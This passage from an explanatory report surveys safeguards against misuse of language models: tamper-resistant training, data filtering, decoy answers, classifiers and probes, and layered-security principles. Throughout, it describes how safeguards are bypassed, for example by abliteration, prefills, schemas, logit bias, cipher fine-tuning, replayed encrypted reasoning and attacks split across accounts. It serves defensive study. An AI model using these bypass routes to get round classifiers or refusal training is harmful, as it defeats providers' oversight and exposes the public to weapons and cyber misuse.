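where ℓ is the usual training loss, y⁻ a harmful answer, y⁺ a safe one, and the constants γ set the balance. The first term makes harmful answers unlikely even after abliteration, and the second keeps safe answers likely in the unaltered model.

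On Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced abliteration's success rate from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless instructions, up from zero. The researchers also tested combinations of defenses on Llama 3.1 8B, using BeaverTails requests and a different judge.

| Defense | Success of fine-tuning | Success of abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
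| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43.0% | 67% |

ART helped against abliteration, the attack it simulates, but not against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR gave some protection against both, though abliteration still worked two-thirds of the time. SEAM barely helped against fine-tuning, the attack it was designed for, but the researchers had trained it on different data than Wang and colleagues used. Abliteration worked 83% of the time against TAR alone, compared with 26% in the first experiment, which suggests that the choice of judge and test questions had a large effect.

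All of these methods leave most of the model's dangerous knowledge in place and are meant to make it hard to reach. Kuo and colleagues conclude that robust protection will require removing the knowledge.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

An attacker who removes a model's refusals still cannot extract information the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to biological threats.

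The researchers used a language model to extract a list of terms from about 24,000 scientific documents on the subject. Software then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents. A milder version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last phase of training. Filtering increased the computation required by less than 1%.

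The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated abilities. On questions about dangerous biology, they scored no better than chance when they could not compare the possible answers. They also stayed resistant to relearning this knowledge through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Attackers can usually undo safeguards added after pretraining with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid Circuit Breakers, the method that disrupts a model's processing of harmful content.

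Running ten thousand steps is not very hard in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. O'Brien and colleagues think the attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training data. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous text. But nobody knows how much dangerous text an attacker would need.

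#### When the prompt supplies the information

Filtering does not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding Circuit Breakers made them worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

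This may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right document could read it without a model. But a more capable model could help a novice understand and combine several documents, and a multiple-choice test where the abstract contains the answer does not measure that ability.

Filtering also appears to work better for facts than for behavior. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text from training data found that the models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency to be abusive or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on particular facts. They also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

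#### Later work on filtering

A filter needs accurate labels for an enormous amount of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents, so removing whole documents can discard too much. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) discusses an alternative in which training confines dangerous knowledge to certain weights, which the developer then deletes. Earlier work found that this approach can still work when labeling misses half of the harmful examples, a rate at which filtering fails.

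Developers may also be able to make filtered knowledge harder to relearn. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical research as a harmless stand-in. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning data as one trained with filtering alone to match an unfiltered model on medical papers.

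Relearning speed is an imperfect measure of what a model has forgotten. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering makes the weights statistically independent of the removed examples but does not limit how easily the model can learn similar material later. In a supporting experiment on the Deep Ignorance models, rewriting some of the weights without changing a model's outputs reversed which of two models relearned faster. This result applies to a particular fine-tuning setup, but it means that some of the measured resistance may come from how the weights happen to be arranged.

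### Giving the attacker wrong answers

Filtering has to happen before or during pretraining, so it cannot help a developer whose model already has the dangerous knowledge. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) suggests letting attackers remove the refusals but making the answers they then get unreliable. The released model refuses dangerous requests as usual. After abliteration, it answers them fluently but often gets a critical detail wrong.

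The first stage of training minimises

L_decoy + L_refuse + 2 · L_KL.

L_decoy is the loss on false answers to dangerous requests, computed while the software simulates abliteration. The other two terms apply to the normal model: L_refuse keeps its refusals likely, and L_KL penalises changes in its responses to harmless requests. In a second stage, the software repeatedly attacks the model, samples its answers, and trains it to prefer flawed answers to usable ones.

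A behavior can stay hidden until someone edits a model's weights. Russinovich, of Microsoft, demonstrated this with a harmless marker phrase. A model trained to produce the phrase under simulated abliteration produced it in 0.55% of its answers normally and 99.98% after a real attack.

The full method met its targets on seven of eight models. GPT-4.1 judged that, after abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to dangerous requests had a flaw that would make the procedure fail. This was 27 to 84 percentage points more than for the same models without the defense. Training the defended Qwen3-14B to comply, with no reward for correctness, removed its refusals but left over half of its answers flawed.

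An attacker can still find correct answers by asking repeatedly. Russinovich sampled 64 answers to each of 24 requests and combined the most common version of each detail. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B but 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. The defense also fails if the developer has already published the original model, and it does nothing against a jailbreak that leaves the weights unchanged.

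A flawed procedure could still injure the attacker or people nearby, for example through a mistake in handling chemicals. The judge did not assess this risk, only whether the procedure would work as written. Russinovich acknowledges that a safe release would need closer control over what the false answers contain.

### Testing what attackers could make of a release

Since none of these safeguards is secure, a developer can estimate how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this in 2025 before releasing gpt-oss, its open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as they could.

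The researchers imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals almost to zero without harming the model's abilities. They then gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on hacking challenges.

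Testing only the released version is misleading. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after the hostile training it did better than human experts.

Wallace and colleagues judged the overall risk by comparing these versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company considered to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on tests from the nonprofit SecureBio. The hacking version did worse than o3, and neither completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

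OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used this evidence. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach the High threshold, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Its internal safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the threshold. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

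Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the second question. If each developer compares its model only with those already available, a series of small steps could lead to a very dangerous open model without any single release seeming important. A fixed threshold guards against this only if the tests come close to what real attackers can do. The researchers had limited training data, used fairly simple tools, and did not put back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. An attacker can also apply better methods to the same weights years later.

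The tests did suggest that a mild filter achieves little. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction.

#### What open weights are good for

The comparison with existing models also supports publishing weights. If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives everyone else of its benefits. Users can run an open model on their own machines without sending private data to a provider, adapt it to their needs, and keep it for as long as they like. OpenAI's fine-tuning customers cannot keep using their models after the company retires them.

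Open weights are also important for safety research. Researchers needed more access than an ordinary API gives to locate refusal in a model's activations and to show how shallow refusal training can be. O'Brien and colleagues add that open models make AI more transparent and spread power more widely. They published their own filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the difference.

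Most of these benefits do not depend on the model knowing how to make a biological weapon, which is a strong argument for combining open release with careful filtering. Filtering would mainly hurt biologists and medical researchers, who have legitimate uses for some of the same knowledge. A hosted service could give approved researchers access to a separate database of this material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, but the developer of an open model cannot control who adds the missing information.

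## Classifiers and probes run by the provider

A provider that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can check every exchange with software that customers can't change. These checks don't depend on the model refusing, so they can still work after a jailbreak, a prefill or a fine-tuning job has overcome its refusal training. Different checks catch different things, depending on which part of the exchange they cover.

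### Four places to check an exchange

A classifier on the request needs to run only once, and if it blocks the request, the provider doesn't have to generate an answer. The user has to wait for the classifier's result unless the provider starts generating the answer in the meantime. The main weakness is that the request alone may not show what the answer will contain.

A classifier on the answer checks for harmful content, however the user obtained it. Holding back a long answer until it is complete would make the service feel slow, so a streaming classifier updates its score as the text grows. The software cuts the answer off when the score passes a threshold, but the user may already have received part of it. This takes more computing because the classifier has to process every token the model writes.

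Some answers are ambiguous on their own. "Yes, 40 grams is enough" might be about sugar or about an explosive. An exchange classifier therefore processes the request and the answer together. In the earlier notation, the provider computed f(q) for the request q and g(m(q)) for the answer. An exchange classifier instead computes

e(q, a₁, …, aₜ)

at intervals, where a₁, …, aₜ are the tokens of the answer so far. The software can reuse its earlier work on the request, so each check adds little more than the cost of the new tokens.

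A probe uses activations that the main model computes anyway, so it adds almost no delay or cost. But activations differ between models, so the provider has to train a new probe for each one.

The customer options described in earlier sections affect these checks differently.

| Check | Prefill | Logit bias and schemas | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request classifier | No effect | Misses intent placed in a schema, unless it also receives the schema | Misses requests in a cipher the model has learned |
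| Answer classifier | Still covers the answer | Still covers the answer | Misses answers in a cipher |
| Exchange classifier | Still covers both | Still covers the answer, even if part of the request was in a schema | Misses exchanges in a cipher |
| Probe | No effect on the prompt's activations | Uses activations from before these settings act | May become less accurate as the weights change |

### Anthropic's classifiers for weapons questions

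*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced two classifiers, one for requests and one for answers as they are generated. The "constitution" is a written description of what is harmful and what is acceptable in a subject such as chemical weapons. Anthropic's researchers used it to generate large amounts of synthetic training text, which they varied through data augmentation. They also included large pools of harmless text to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the description and generate new training data.

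*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version added 23% to computing costs and refused 0.38% of production traffic. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have refused 3,800 of them, and most were probably harmless, since few customers ask about nerve agents.

In further testing at Anthropic, some attacks evaded the classifiers by hiding the harmful request inside a longer input, and others by producing answers whose meaning was unclear without the request. These disguises also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find methods that reduced the model's capability less.

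Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, then looked for ways to reduce the computation it needed. They tested each system by offering people bounties to find a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of criteria. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from an unprotected model, and a strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions.

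| System | Computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

*Computing cost is relative to the first system*

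The third system saves money by running the larger classifier on only about 10% of traffic. If the small classifier costs a third as much as the large one, the average cost per exchange is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 43%, of the cost of running the large one every time. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because it never blocks anything by itself. Newer models and more efficient software provided the rest of the savings.

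The three newer systems had too few vulnerabilities to rank them against each other. Together they had 8 in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design, which is moderate evidence that checking the request and answer together helps. The comparison isn't exact, because the systems protected different models and the researchers changed the questions and bounties between rounds. No participant found a strategy that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions from either of the last two systems. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

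The last system's refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. That rate is far below the 2025 version's 0.38%. But the old design, as rebuilt for this study, refused only 0.073%, so little of that improvement comes from the new architecture. The new architecture reduces computing much more. If the old design still added 23% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%.

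#### Training a probe to score unfinished answers

For each token, the probe in the last system computes a weighted sum of the activations from all the network's layers. During training, the software averages this score over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger a block. The harder problem is that each training label describes a whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. If two exchanges open identically but only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet.

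The researchers therefore weighted the loss at each token t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ),

where zₜ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all tokens s in the exchange. If the opening of a harmful exchange scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, each token in the later passage has e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight. Training then mostly ignores the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts most of the weight on whichever passage scores highest, so a confident false alarm is heavily penalised.

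Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. On roughly 7,000 jailbreak attempts by people whose work was not in the training data, the best probe missed about 1.4%, almost as few as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone because the two made different mistakes. The probe was more likely to flag harmless scientific requests, which is a good reason not to let it block anything by itself.

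### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, a harder subject because such requests look much like those of programmers and security staff. The probes read only Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations on the prompt. The researchers trained them on ordinary traffic, attack requests labelled by security experts, harmless questions that sound like attacks, and synthetic conversations that either turned malicious or stayed harmless.

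The researchers chose each probe's threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Nearly all traffic is harmless, so even a low false alarm rate affects many people.

| Error | Probe that averages over all tokens | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
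| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because the harmless text outweighed the attack. If 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.999. The selected probe instead takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which in this example is 5. Using the highest score risks false alarms, because a long prompt has many chances to trigger one. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much.

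The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model classifier. Kramár and colleagues also combined the two, sending cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash only when the probe's result was uncertain. The combination had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlapped. Google DeepMind has since used the findings to deploy probes against cyber misuse in Gemini products.

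This is far from a complete defense, as the last row of the table shows. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. They tested only prompts, so checking the answer too might catch some of what the probes missed.

### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations can use. The two differ in their classifiers. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

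Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes a probe that screens all traffic for cyber misuse and passes suspicious conversations to a classifier. The system then combines the outputs of both. Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, versions of them altered to resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from automated red-teaming. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

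A block can come before the answer starts or partway through. The API then returns a refusal signal, usually with a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and other harms. Customers can have the API automatically send many blocked requests to a less capable model. According to Anthropic, the model's own refusals produce the same signal, but the category identifies which classifier acted. This helps developers find the problem, but it also lets attackers learn which safeguard to work on, the kind of information McKenzie and colleagues warned about.

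In three of the categories, Anthropic charges for requests blocked before any output, to discourage people from probing its safeguards on a large scale. It doesn't charge for such requests in the cyber category, where harmless requests are more likely to be blocked.

#### How well the safeguards held

In one test described in the system card, an AI agent tried to make Claude models complete short hacking tasks. It could break a task into parts and rewind the conversation after a block. It got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 57%, but Fable 5 only 5%. In a public bounty programme with about 100,000 attempts, nobody found a universal jailbreak, and two attacks succeeded on single tasks. Participants attacked Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, had no API access and couldn't rewind a conversation after a block, so a well-equipped attacker might do better.

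Experts at the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task. Another tester tried 30 published jailbreaks on single requests, and none worked. The contrast suggests that tests with known jailbreaks are poor predictors of how a safeguard will hold up against skilled people who develop their own.

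#### Deliberate false alarms

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a "safety margin". A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Fable 5 had a larger margin than earlier models, and its classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's classifiers initially covered most of biology and chemistry.

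The margin has moved in both directions since then. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same ones, but still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique over 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. The cyber classifiers on Fable 5.1 had a wider margin again, but Anthropic says it reduced false positives, which it defines as blocks on uses the classifiers aren't intended to stop.

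### Misuse that a single request doesn't reveal

A classifier may need a long conversation before it can recognise an attack. On one test of hacking ability, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. An attacker can keep each conversation short by spreading the work over many sessions or accounts.

Repeated attempts are a related problem. Anthropic gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will work. Suppose a classifier blocks each variation with a probability of 99%, independently of the others. Someone who sends 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. If the provider keeps a record of blocks and closes the account after ten, the chance falls to about 10%, even though the classifier is no more accurate.

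For this reason, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 to 5.2, including on other companies' cloud platforms. Automated systems review the data, and by default Anthropic's staff can't read it. Records of normal activity can also reveal that credentials were stolen, because a thief tends to use an account differently from its owner.

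Retention creates a new store of sensitive information, and many companies objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft and others restricted their internal use of the models, and that OpenAI had announced a system for monitoring safety without keeping customers' prompts and answers.

In September, Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exemption from retention, though the real-time classifiers still apply to them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the planned replacement, in which customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage. Automated systems look for patterns of misuse and report them to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. This arrangement suits a customer such as a bank with a compromised employee account, but it offers less protection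 if the customer is the attacker. Linking accounts at different companies may also be harder when each company holds its own records.

### Where these checks fall short

A classifier classifies a text by its meaning, but the same text can be harmless or dangerous depending on who sent it. A criminal and a security tester with a client's permission may both ask for help breaking into a network. Anthropic therefore blocks much legitimate security work on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to users it knows are trustworthy. Better training data can reduce ordinary mistakes, but it can't supply information about the sender that is missing from the conversation.

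The checks also cover only the text the provider sends them, which may not include a schema or hidden reasoning. A provider has to consider this each time it adds a feature.

These checks don't protect a copy of the weights that has left the provider's servers. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, someone who stole the public model's weights would also have the restricted model.

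## Choosing the layer for a safeguard

In each of the six cases below, an attacker got past a safeguard by changing something it depended on.

| Safeguard | Its layer | Where the attacker acted | Access needed | Main repair | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Weights | Weights, through uploaded training data | Fine-tuning account | Screen the data, audit the job and test the result, or close the service | False alarms, or no custom models |
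| Refusal training | Weights | API, by writing the start of the answer | API account with prefill | Reject prefills, or train the model to recover | Less control over format, or more mistaken refusals |
| Refusal training and request filters | Weights and API | Decoding, through a schema or logit bias | API account | Send the schema to the filter, check the answer, limit logit bias | Delays and fewer options |
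| Encrypted reasoning, and training not to disclose it | API and weights | API, by giving the encrypted text to another model | API account | Tie the text to an account, a model and a conversation | Errors when software edits a conversation |
| Refusal training | Weights | Activations, or a direct edit to the weights | Copy of the weights | Spread refusal over several directions (partial) | More refusals of harmless requests |
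| Training that resists tampering | Weights | Weights, by retraining or abliteration | Copy of the weights | Filter dangerous material out of the training data | Less help for biologists and medical researchers |

Prefills and schemas defeat refusal training even though they act higher in the stack than the weights, where that training is stored. A defender should identify what each safeguard depends on, because these dependencies don't always follow the order of the layers in a diagram.

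### Three kinds of repair

A provider can remove the access that the attacker used, as Anthropic did when it stopped accepting prefills. A rule like this is reliable because enforcing it doesn't require judging whether a request is harmful. But honest customers lose the feature too, and nobody can remove access to weights that people have already downloaded. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey published in August 2026, lists access control as one of five current safeguard practices, along with data filtering, post-training techniques such as refusal training, monitoring, and evaluations before release.

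If the feature is worth keeping, the provider can add a check at the layer the attacker used, such as auditing fine-tuning jobs or tying encrypted reasoning to one account. How well the check works depends on what it has to detect. A server can determine with near certainty whether a block of reasoning came from a particular account. It is much harder to tell whether a training file will weaken refusals, and even the best auditing agents missed many attacks.

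The provider can also make the safeguard independent of the layer under attack. Training on recovery examples does this for prefill attacks, and filtering the training data does it for attacks that remove refusals. These repairs can withstand unforeseen attacks, but they tend to need new training and can make the model less useful to honest customers.

### Meaning at the top, coverage at the bottom

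Controls near the top of the stack can use the most information about what a request means. An application's developer knows that the product is a homework tutor, and a classifier at the API can read the whole exchange. But anyone who calls the API directly bypasses the application's controls, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without the classifier. Disk encryption works at a lower layer. It covers every byte of the weights, whichever program tries to read them, but it can't distinguish a chemistry lesson from instructions for making nerve gas.

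Refusal training is unusual among low-level safeguards because it responds to the meaning of a request. But it is a learned tendency, so it is less reliable than people expect a low-level control to be.

#### Complete mediation

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check that every access to every object is authorized, including during startup, recovery and maintenance. It also requires a reliable way to identify who is making each request. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because a person's authority may have changed since.

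Several language model failures fit this description. When customers replayed encrypted reasoning, the server checked that the text was unaltered but not who was presenting it. OpenAI's compaction feature, a kind of maintenance that summarises long conversations, gave attackers another way to move reasoning between models. A provider that tests a model before release and then lets customers fine-tune it is relying on a remembered result, because fine-tuning changes the weights that were tested.

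The principle applies only partly to AI models. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. A model's knowledge of toxic chemicals shares the same weights as ordinary chemistry, so it isn't a separate object that can be walled off, and nobody can point to a step in the forward pass where the model accesses it. There is also no list of people who may read each fact. A provider can run every request and answer through a classifier, but the classifier has to estimate what the text means, so it might check every answer and still let through 1% of the harmful ones.

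Complete mediation has been difficult even in ordinary software. Smith (2012) wrote in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* that some of the principles had become staples of security practice, while complete mediation had "failed to thrive".

Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is easier to apply to an AI provider. Under this principle, a system denies access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in such a rule usually locks out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas nobody may notice when a faulty rule for keeping people out lets them in. Refusal training and classifiers can fail unnoticed in this way, because they let through whatever they don't recognise as harmful. But a provider can have its API reject any setting that its safety staff haven't reviewed.

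#### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues for moving some functions up the stack because they can work completely and correctly only with knowledge held by the application at each end of the system. A lower layer can provide a partial version, which may improve performance but can't replace the check at the ends.

The main example in "End-to-End Arguments in System Design" is copying a file from computer A to computer B. The network can check each packet of data, but a disk may misread the file, a program may miscopy it, or a computer may crash. To catch all of these errors, B can read back the file it has stored, calculate a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole contents) and send it to A to compare with the original file's checksum. With this check in place, a more reliable network only reduces how often the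 computers have to retry.

Programmers using a network at MIT went without that final comparison. The network checked data on each hop between machines, so they assumed their files were safe. But the data was unprotected inside each gateway, a computer that linked two parts of the network. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and some people had to correct their damaged source code by hand from old printouts.

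Harmfulness also depends on the whole exchange. A check on the finished answer can catch dangerous instructions whether the customer got them with a prefill, a schema or a biased token. A filter that checks only the prompt is more like the MIT network's checks on each hop, because it can miss the harmful part of a request when that part is in the schema.

The comparison has two limits. A classifier is less reliable than a checksum, which gives a nearly certain result. And in a file transfer the sender and the recipient want the same outcome, but the person receiving a model's answer may be the attacker. If that person has trained the model to answer in a cipher, the harmful text becomes readable only after they decode it on their own computer, which is the true end of the exchange and a place where the provider cannot run a check.

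For network security, Saltzer and colleagues recommended that applications encrypt their own data, because encryption by the network leaves the data exposed once it arrives. They made an exception for a user who deliberately sends out information that should stay secret, because automatic encryption by the network doesn't depend on that user's cooperation. Safeguards against misuse can't depend on the user's cooperation either, so the end-to-end argument supports checking the finished answer but doesn't support leaving the check to the customer's application.

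Both papers present their principles as guidance, not absolute rules. Saltzer and colleagues stress that designers have to identify the ends carefully. In a live phone call, a brief crackle is better than a delay, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat what was lost. For a recorded message, accuracy matters more than speed. Similarly, if a person only reads an AI model's answer, the provider can check the text before delivering it. But if the model runs commands on a computer, the provider has to check each command before it runs, because a check on the final message would come too late.

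The two principles are compatible if a provider uses them for different jobs. It can judge meaning at the layer where the full exchange is available, and use simple, strict rules at the other layers to stop customers from bypassing that judgment.

### Questions for a defender

A defender should first list what each kind of user can reach. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, describes a gradient of access to models, from a hosted service through an ordinary API and a fine-tuning API to the weights and the training data. The list should also include other companies' services, since Microsoft planned to keep some OpenAI models open to fine-tuning after OpenAI restricted its own service. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege, users should have only the access they need for their work. A company that uses a model to sort email probably needs neither logit bias nor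 fine-tuning.

The defender can then write down what the control assumes about the layers it relies on. Let R be the set of things a user can change and A the set of things that must stay fixed for the control to work. The control is in doubt for that user if the two sets overlap:

R ∩ A ≠ ∅.

Refusal training depends on the opening of the answer, the choice of tokens, the activations and the weights. A customer with prefill can change the opening. A classifier on the finished answer depends on its own software and on being able to read the text. Prefill changes neither, but fine-tuning can make the text unreadable to the classifier.

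A control that nobody can bypass may still lack the information it needs. A filter that checks each request separately can't detect an attack spread over 50 accounts. A classifier can't tell a criminal from a security tester who sends the same request, so the provider also needs information about the customer.

A safeguard can cause legitimate users to make mistakes and do extra work, as well as lose features. A provider can measure some of these effects, for example by counting how many customers use logit bias before removing the option. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted protections to be easy enough that people would routinely apply them correctly. Anthropic's rules for preserved reasoning are demanding by this standard, since a developer who deletes a password from a conversation also has to remember that the hidden reasoning may repeat it.

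Finally, the defender should ask what remains if the control fails. Saltzer and Schroeder suggest comparing the work needed to get around a mechanism with the attacker's resources. A four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. Trying them all by hand at a terminal would take a long time, but a computer that tries a million per second needs less than half a second. Saltzer and Schroeder warn that the work often can't be calculated, because an attacker may find a flaw instead of trying every combination. The same is true of refusal training, which takes far more resources to build than to remove.

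A record of the failure is also worth having. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an excellent padlock, which a thief can break into, but only by leaving visible damage. A provider that hosts its model and keeps good logs can close the attacker's account and repair the classifier. The developer of an open-weight model usually has no record of what people do with it on their own machines.

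### When several safeguards share a gap

Suppose a provider has two filters that each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, get past both. Now suppose 5% of harmful requests take a route that neither filter covers, such as a schema. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595,

or 5.95%. Almost all of that comes from the uncovered route.

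A third independent filter of the same quality would reduce the total only to about 5.1% if it had the same gap. Extending one of the existing filters to the schema, where it again misses 10%, would do much more:

0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0145,

or 1.45%. The provider can't simply assume this miss rate, though, because filters that worked well on ordinary requests missed most of those that attackers had divided between a prompt and a schema.

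Filters also tend to make some of the same mistakes, especially if their developers trained them on similar data. If the second filter misses half of what gets past the first, 5% of requests get past both even without an uncovered route. The uncovered route raises the total to 9.75%.

The figure of 5% is unlikely to stay the same either, because attackers learn from one another. If half of them start using the uncovered route, 50.5% of harmful requests get through, even though neither filter has become worse. Ordinary testing may not reveal this, because a team that sends 10,000 harmful requests through the normal message box will see about 100 succeed and report a rate of 1%.

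Defense in depth works best when the safeguards depend on different things. Two classifiers that read the same text will both fail against a cipher. Vetting customers before they can fine-tune a model doesn't depend on reading the model's answers, so it can still help.

### One provider, four new features

In this example, a company sells access to a chat model through an API. Customers control only the system prompts and messages. The company has filtered most text about biological weapons out of the training data and trained the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs one classifier on prompts and another on answers, and it closes accounts after repeated blocks.

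#### Output schemas

The company first lets customers use a schema to specify the format of an answer. The prompt classifier no longer covers everything the customer sends, and refusal training may fail if the schema leaves no room for a refusal. The answer classifier, the account records and the data filtering still work.

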